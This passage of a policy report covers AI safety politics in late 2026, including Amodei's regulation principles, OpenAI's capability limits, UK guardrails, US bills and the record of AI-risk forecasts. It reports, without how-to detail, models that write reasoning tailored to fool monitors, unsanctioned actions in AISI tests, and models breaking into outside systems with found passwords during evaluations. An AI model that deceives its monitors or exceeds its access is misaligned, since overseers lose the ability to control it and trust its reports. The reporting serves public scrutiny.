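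Trump's strongest reason against slowing down was competition with China. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage over every other, even a short delay is dangerous. But the size of that advantage also makes an unsafe race more likely, and Trump did not explain how the winner would control what it had built. Amodei also wanted to stay ahead of China, but he reached a different conclusion because he thought American companies might lose control of their AI first.

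On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to maintain internal controls, engage an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

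The accord resembles Amodei's first step but lacks the force of law. If an auditor finds that a company has ignored its own controls, or if the company dismisses the auditor, the government cannot use the accord to fine the company or stop a training run. Zuckerberg and Huang signed it two weeks after arguing against a general slowdown. They could do so without changing their minds because the controls, auditors and committees concern how a company supervises its work and let it set its own pace.

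## October to December 2026: renewed appeals and the political response

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. METR reported in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. If so, Anthropic's pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help.

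METR's estimate is better evidence of this acceleration than the companies' own accounts, but readers can't check it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR considered most informative.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

Mills's report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI came out on 24 November. Her unnamed sources agreed that the models were worrying but disagreed about what to do. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, some thought the companies could fix the problems and others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use. One option was to offer the models' abilities only through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians.

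Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since one of the two models involved was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

A researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Developers have often looked for dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model that learns to write what its monitors want to see can pass this check while doing something else, so passing it would no longer be reassuring. According to the sources, some models already do this, but outsiders have not seen transcripts from them.

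Claims about the models' abilities are easier to test. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* repeats Mills's report that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians can check a proof once they have it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

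Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*. The only sources for this account are unnamed staff.

Six days later Amodei confirmed some of what Anthropic was doing. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company had pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones and delayed pretraining of the next. The pause in releases was to last until Anthropic became better at detecting misuse by customers, and Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay. These reasons differed from the staff's fears about models deceiving their testers, so he did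 not confirm the most alarming part of Mills's report.

There is some independent evidence on containment. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. These cases make the staff accounts more believable, but they cannot show whether the unreleased models are worse.

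### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on 30 November as an outline for American legislation. The table lists each of his five principles alongside what Anthropic said it was already doing.

| Principle | What a law would require | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An audited assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally | Assessments before more powerful training runs, approved by a senior safety officer |
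| Testing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, with power to block a model | Voluntary testing |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with access like an employee's | Some outside evaluators already admitted |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor | 14 days |
| Safety thresholds | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security | General releases on hold until misuse detection improves |

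In January, Amodei had asked mainly for disclosure, but he now wanted the government to be able to stop a model. His new proposal would also have outside testers judge the model, whereas a disclosure law relies on the company to describe it.

Amodei also wanted these rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. AI companies have often asked Congress to override state law, which is called preemption, because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Amodei opposed broad preemption. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he added that a company that obeyed the new rules should still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

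### How the waiting period would work

Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and keeps the chain reaction from running away. The wait interrupts recursive self-improvement and gives people time to study the new model first. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much this might achieve. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model with its present tools, and each new model doubles the speed of research. During the wait, engineers keep working with the older models they are allowed to use. The table gives the day each model would be ready.

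| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Second | 270 | 277 | 315 |
| Third | 315 | 329 | 405 |
| Fourth | 338 | 359 | 450 |

With a 90-day wait, the engineers work at the old speed for 90 days after day 180 and finish half of the second model. They then use the first model to finish the other half in 45 days. By the fourth model, the 90-day wait has delayed progress by about 16 weeks and the 14-day wait by three.

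Even with the longer wait, development keeps accelerating. The first model takes 180 days and the fourth takes 45, because the older models become powerful enough to speed up research by themselves. This supports Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, who told TechCrunch, as quoted by Common Dreams, that nothing Amodei proposed would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". To hold the pace steady in this example, the agency would have to keep extending the wait or restrict the older models too.

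If AI turns out to help little with research, the wait will cause little delay. If each model sped up research by only 10%, for example, a 90-day wait would delay the second model by about eight days. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose this rule than to oppose a fixed ban on training.

The waiting period alone would not stop a company from selling the model. Anthropic's 14-day version also exempts safety work, and a law would probably need the same exemption, since the wait is partly meant for studying the model. But the exemption is hard to police, because an engineer who uses a new model to find faults in training code may make the next model both safer and more capable.

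Amodei's embedded evaluators could check compliance by examining company records of which model did each research task. They would also need a definition of a model that advances the frontier, or a company could release a series of small updates and claim that none of them qualified. A developer could also get around the law by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which can pass on much of the larger model's ability. The law would have to cover those smaller models, and rival labs that buy access to the new model while its maker waits.

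All this depends on evaluators seeing the records. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators have not fully received the employee-like access that was promised, because the labs have intellectual property to protect. METR's experience with redactions suggests the same.

### Anthropic's own restraint

Amodei wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14-day rule requires. He said that the company might lengthen its wait over time and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately improving the next. In the example, though, 14 days made little difference. Competition is the obvious explanation for Anthropic's shorter wait. By his account, American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead.

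The six-week delay applied to a different stage, moving the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. In the meantime, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment and security, with more than 100 others to follow.

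One critic on X suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. But the company had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus in late October, before Mills's report and Amodei's essay, and said it was meant to protect the model from theft. This makes it less likely that Amodei invented the safety reason in November, though the delay could have had more than one cause.

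### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Their main argument is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. People could not tell whether to accept its advice, so they would have to trust it or ignore it.

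Amodei's proposed waiting period limits how fast AI improves, but Altman and Brockman would also limit how capable it becomes, even if alignment succeeded. Their limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with evidence that people can still monitor what a model does.

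They suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 5. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverses, which heavily penalizes a model for being confident and wrong.

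OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between labs and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity is a poor guide to how far a model exceeds human ability at other tasks.

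The two proposals differ most on who would decide. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman want standards shared by the labs and give governments no specific role. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products would also raise the antitrust problem that the July signers faced.

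In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That is a strong statement from the head of a company pursuing superintelligence, but it cannot bind OpenAI until someone defines what would count as surrendering control.

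Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI had taken a similar position a year earlier, calling for a "humanist superintelligence" that would remain subordinate to people. Around the time of the two essays, rival executives were criticizing what they took to be a common view inside Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. In a reply that Mowshowitz quoted in full, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted this and said that turning government over to AI would be a terrible idea. He said that letting AI design a drug or write a program was different and often worthwhile, but that letting it build its successors too autonomously might need limits.

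### Burnham and the G20

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a similar warning on the same day. He told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that the world was at a "tipping point". He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute's judgment that no reliable evidence shows that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

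The letter is important because the institute tests frontier models but doesn't sell any. The uncertainty in the letter is also appropriate, since a lack of evidence that safety methods will work isn't evidence that they will fail.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that Burnham wanted other countries to accept:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
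- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third resemble measures Amodei wanted in law, and inspectors could check whether companies complied. The first mostly restates the problem of alignment and control, which nobody has solved for superintelligence. Burnham did not propose a waiting period or a ban.

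Burnham had offered Britain as an "honest broker" in a September speech to the United Nations, reported in The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Britain would lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hoped its members would agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The leaders' summit was due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That was more than two months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a swarm of agents might take over the internet. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit and said the institute would publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

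Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, two days before he addressed the committee. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's first essay in September, but Google did not visibly slow down that autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The US government was the main obstacle to Burnham's plan. President Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails, and the American counterpart of Burnham's institute received about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In September the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

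### Who would pay for the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a regulatory capture argument based on fixed costs. If a safety assessment costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%.

Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, and training a frontier model already costs far more than an assessment. But a shortage of qualified assessors could delay a new competitor for months. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had thought much more about aligning AI than about aligning the officials who would control it. A government power to block models would need limits and a right of appeal, and a broad outline does not provide them.

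David Sacks argued in September that if Amodei truly believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. That is a fair challenge to Amodei's conduct, but it is not an argument against the rules he proposed, which Congress could impose on Anthropic regardless of who runs it.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies already had enough reason to be careful, and he did not think that staff fears justified new regulation. He said that labs whose models proved unsafe would have to shut down, and that the civil and criminal liability for serious damage would be "incredible". Liability needs no inspectors and lets companies choose their own safeguards. But courts usually act after the harm, a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei wanted both liability and regulation for this reason, and Mowshowitz agreed that liability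 was not enough on its own.

Critics of Anthropic's motives pointed to its flotation, which raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay. The company had also told investors that it needed a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases to stay at the frontier. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay.

Anthropic's shares slipped below their offer price on the day of Mills's report and rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors evidently did not expect the proposed rules to ruin the company. But the rise is only weak evidence that Amodei wrote the essay to help the share price, because Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, which could also have lifted the shares.

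Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's principles but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws and suggested that Congress test this by writing the principles into a bill. Amodei had promised to make advocating them one of his top priorities, so the company's lobbying in 2027 should show whether Bullock's prediction was right.

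### The complaint that the plan asks too little

Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about liability and preemption but thought the plan lacked adequate enforcement. A company could meet a requirement for risk reports by writing a document only to comply. He noted that Anthropic had written one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own use. Testing has the same weakness unless a bad result has consequences.

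He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believed companies could build superintelligence safely. Amodei had promised to stop if he ceased to believe this, but had not said what evidence would change his mind or whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China and every other developer. His answer about the pause would show whether he objected to pausing mainly because of enforcement or because he thought the benefits of AI justified some risk, which people could debate directly.

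Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, doubted that any system of case-by-case approval could work. They argued that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what a model might do later, so an approval could make dangerous work appear safe. This is a serious problem for Amodei's second and fifth principles, which depend on tests, but less so for the waiting period, which applies whether or not a test finds anything.

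### Bills in Congress

Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* said the results and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. In an Annenberg survey earlier in the year, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, had said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. By the start of December, Congress had still not passed a law limiting frontier AI. The table covers the main proposals except the whistleblower bill.

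| Proposal | Sponsor | Main content | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Published safety frameworks, annual audits, licensed assessors for the largest developers | Introduced in July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until Congress regulates it | Introduced in September |
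| Mandatory federal review | Representative Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Review of the most advanced models by a government agency | Proposal, September |
| Frontier AI framework | Senator Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Six principles, including federal standards and disclosure | Outline, 7 October |
| Three export-control bills | Supported by Amodei and OpenAI | Tracking of AI chips; tighter limits on chipmaking equipment; an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China | In negotiation for the annual defence bill |

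Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the 269-page June draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the software industry supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation and consumer groups attacked the restriction on states. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

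The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced the following month, would override state law more selectively. According to amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, it would require assessment by licensed organizations only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This answers much of the objection about startups. The assessors would judge whether a company's safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally. An annual review would check for a shortage of assessors.

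OpenAI's lobbyists backed parts of the bill, even though Altman and Brockman left governments out of their November proposal. Gottheimer thought private auditors were not enough and wanted a government agency to review the models. Companies would find it harder to influence an agency through fees, but the agency would face the pay gap that Karpf described.

The bill by Sanders and Casar is much closer to what the most frightened insiders want than Cantwell's far milder outline. Sanders has proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for developing superintelligence. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomed Cantwell's reliance on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose standards are usually voluntary. Voluntary standards are easier to update as models change, but they would not stop a company from racing to build more advanced AI.

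Amodei supported the chip controls partly to answer the worry that China would catch up while American companies waited. Congress had to pass the defence bill before the end of the year, so those controls had the clearest path into law. The other bills would lapse unless Congress passed them before its term ended on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto anything the new Congress passed, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

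## Have the warnings been accurate, and have they changed minds?

Members of Congress who vote on these bills can check what the people forecasting extinction predicted about earlier systems, though they cannot check the extinction forecast itself. Critics often start with GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company's researchers, who then included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam.

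OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 immediately and larger ones in May and August. It published the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two recent Brown University graduates had built and released their own copy. The episode became a standard example of a false alarm, which is a little harsh, because OpenAI had said only that people might misuse GPT-2 and had described the delay as an experiment. Still, its staff had full access to the model and seem to have overestimated what others would do with it, and insiders who cite what they have seen in unreleased models could make the same mistake.

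### Predictions that have come due

Amodei made a bolder forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Nothing like that had happened across the software industry by September. In October he said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Yet Anthropic's figure for mid-2026 was only a little over 80%, possibly because the company was counting differently. By that figure, his forecast was at least eight months early even for his own company, though right about the direction.

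In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. US unemployment was far below 10% in 2026, but the forecast period doesn't end until May 2030. Because Amodei said "could", almost no outcome would prove the forecast wrong even then.

Other people were wrong in both directions. The forecasts by Musk, McLau and Taelin in the table come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that compares predictions for specific dates with what happened. The superforecasters in the table, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, took part in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction.

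| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025 | Did not happen |
| Victor Taelin | His company will have AGI by the end of 2025, meaning a program as good as he is at proving theorems in a proof assistant | False |
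| Yann LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text alone will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Language models answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |

A single failure does not refute a 60% forecast, since such forecasts should fail four times in ten. McLau may also have been wrong mainly about the date. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mills reported in November 2026 is correct, AI solved one of these problems about a year after his deadline. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance. They did better than the superforecasters but were still badly surprised.

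In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting at each new version of GPT since 2019 that AI could get much more intelligent. Alexander is Pinker's opponent in a heated argument, so he is hardly a neutral judge of Pinker's record. Pinker's main objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to machines. Rising test scores cannot settle that objection, because it is about what intelligence is.

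Lists like these favour memorable claims, so a fairer test is to ask many people the same questions in advance. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best AI to solve 88% of the problems in a standard programming test by the end of the year, and it solved 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than others. Their estimates of when AI will match people can therefore be partly checked now.

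### The grading of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before he wrote *AI 2027*. In a 2021 blog post he predicted what AI would be like each year until 2026, and Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he got nearly all of it right. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022, so these two errors don't fit the usual charge of alarmism. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

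*AI 2027* makes many numerical predictions that outsiders can check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the same team in early 2026, compares them with actual events. It calculates a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65 and finds that most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were on schedule.

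| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the best American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors calculated the overall figure by averaging the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging all the predictions equally would have given 75%. They also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in the model the graph was supposed to represent. The scenario scored lowest on how much AI speeds up AI research. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one author explained that this was mostly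 because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the starting point.

The authors assigned these scores themselves, but they published a spreadsheet that lets others recalculate them. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI automate its own development during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. The authors expected it to happen somewhat later than this simple calculation implies, because computing power and research staff cannot keep growing so fast.

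The title *AI 2027* also suggests more confidence in the year than its writers had. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Sceptics have begun to publish their own forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The Hugging Face attack and METR's estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic already count against both predictions, although "scary" and "meaningfully" are open to interpretation.

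### From capabilities to extinction

*AI 2027* also has a version in which AI deceives its developers and kills nearly everyone, and none of the grading so far is evidence for or against that outcome. A reader of the authors' LessWrong post, also titled *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

An estimate of extinction risk multiplies several probabilities, and checking forecasts of AI capabilities tests only some of them. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 90% chance that AI surpasses people at nearly all work by 2100. One sees a 45% chance that people then lose control of it and a 50% chance that losing control kills everyone, which puts her extinction estimate at about 20%. The other puts those chances at 3% and 4%, for an estimate of about 0.1%. The two would score the same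 on every test of how fast AI improves, even though their extinction estimates differ by a factor of almost 200.

Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true does not help much either, as Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)*. P(doom) is the common shorthand for someone's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. The usual way to test forecasters is to define an outcome, set a deadline and wait. But suppose one person predicts a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another predicts 0.1%, and a listener trusts them equally. Ten years of survival should lower her confidence in the more worried one only from 50% to about 47%, and if extinction happens, nobody is left to check the forecasts. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable", added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

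Harford describes a partial solution. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who pioneered the study of forecasting skill, is involved in a project that uses AI programs to estimate the chance that AI causes losses of different sizes, starting with a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. The programs put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Success at predicting small losses would suggest skill at predicting large ones only if the two have similar causes. A rise in AI-assisted fraud, for instance, would be weak evidence about whether an AI system might seize power.

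### The special-knowledge objection

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think people should not base policy on such estimates at all. In September 2026 they republished a 2024 essay with a new preface as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that forecasters of existential risk have no special knowledge that would give their numbers authority, and that talk of P(doom) serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They do not accuse the forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

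A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents. But no machine has ever wiped out the species that built it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too different to be useful comparisons. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes using the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how societies and superintelligent machines would behave.

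The remaining basis for estimating extinction risk is personal judgment. People have reason to trust a superforecaster's judgment about elections because she has predicted many of them, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say a government needs to be able to explain why it is restricting people, especially when the restrictions burden some much more than others, so a guess that reasonable people can reject is not enough to justify them.

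The estimates vary widely. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She cites a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, from nine forecasters, and a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, from a larger group. Part of that gap comes from asking about different events and dates. The article also attributes to an Anthropic researcher a chance of more than 10% by 2030, but the researcher, Evan Hubinger, had said within a decade.

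Insiders can reply that they do have special knowledge, because they see unreleased models and internal incidents. On some questions, this is a good answer. Someone who has watched a model deceive its testers knows more than an outsider about how common such behaviour is and whether current methods stop it, and both affect the chance of losing control.

But this access is less useful for judging the later steps, such as whether a rogue system could kill everyone or whether governments would stop it in time. People who have it also disagree, as the range of views among Anthropic's own staff shows. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for assuming that Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they make the technology. Employees would have a stronger case if they published dated forecasts of the incidents they expect and outsiders could see that these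 were more accurate than other forecasters' predictions.

Aryeh Englander answered this objection in a comment on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, writing that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. A government that does nothing is acting as though the probability were low, even if nobody states a number. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team behind AI 2027, similarly argues that people cannot label some risks speculative and then give them low priority.

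Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter, raised a problem that affects both optimists and pessimists. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect them, but AI developers are always making their products more controllable, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. A low estimate may already assume that governments will regulate AI, in which case it is circular to cite that estimate as a reason not to regulate.

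### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would agree if they listened to each other for long enough. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists suggested by the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

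For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
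| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had received more attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. If they were right, successful warnings reduce the risk they describe and so become less accurate.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also largely agreed on how capable AI would become. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

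The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In one of their examples, a sceptic who starts at 1% might rise to 3.4% if a dangerous ability appeared and fall to 0.4% if it did not. The gap would narrow so little because even more than tripling her estimate leaves her far below 25%.

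The two groups disagreed mostly about what happens later and how the world works in general. The median worried participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group reasoned from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years, at 30% and 40% for some severe harm from AI, such as extinction or a halving of the population.

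Participants had also joined because they disagreed, so they are a poor guide to how easily ordinary people change their minds. The study took place before any AI system had broken into a company unprompted. Sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of danger than to theory, so it would be useful to ask the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face attack. The peer-reviewed version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

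Several sceptics thought their own estimates of the risk were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. People can therefore agree on what to do even if their estimates differ widely.

### What happens when people hear a warning

Hardly anyone seems to have run the most direct experiment, showing a warning from AI experts to a random half of a large sample and questioning everyone again months later. Hoes and Gilardi come closest, but they used news headlines and asked their questions within minutes.

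*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports identical surveys of 89 people before and after they attended a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University in March 2026. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people.

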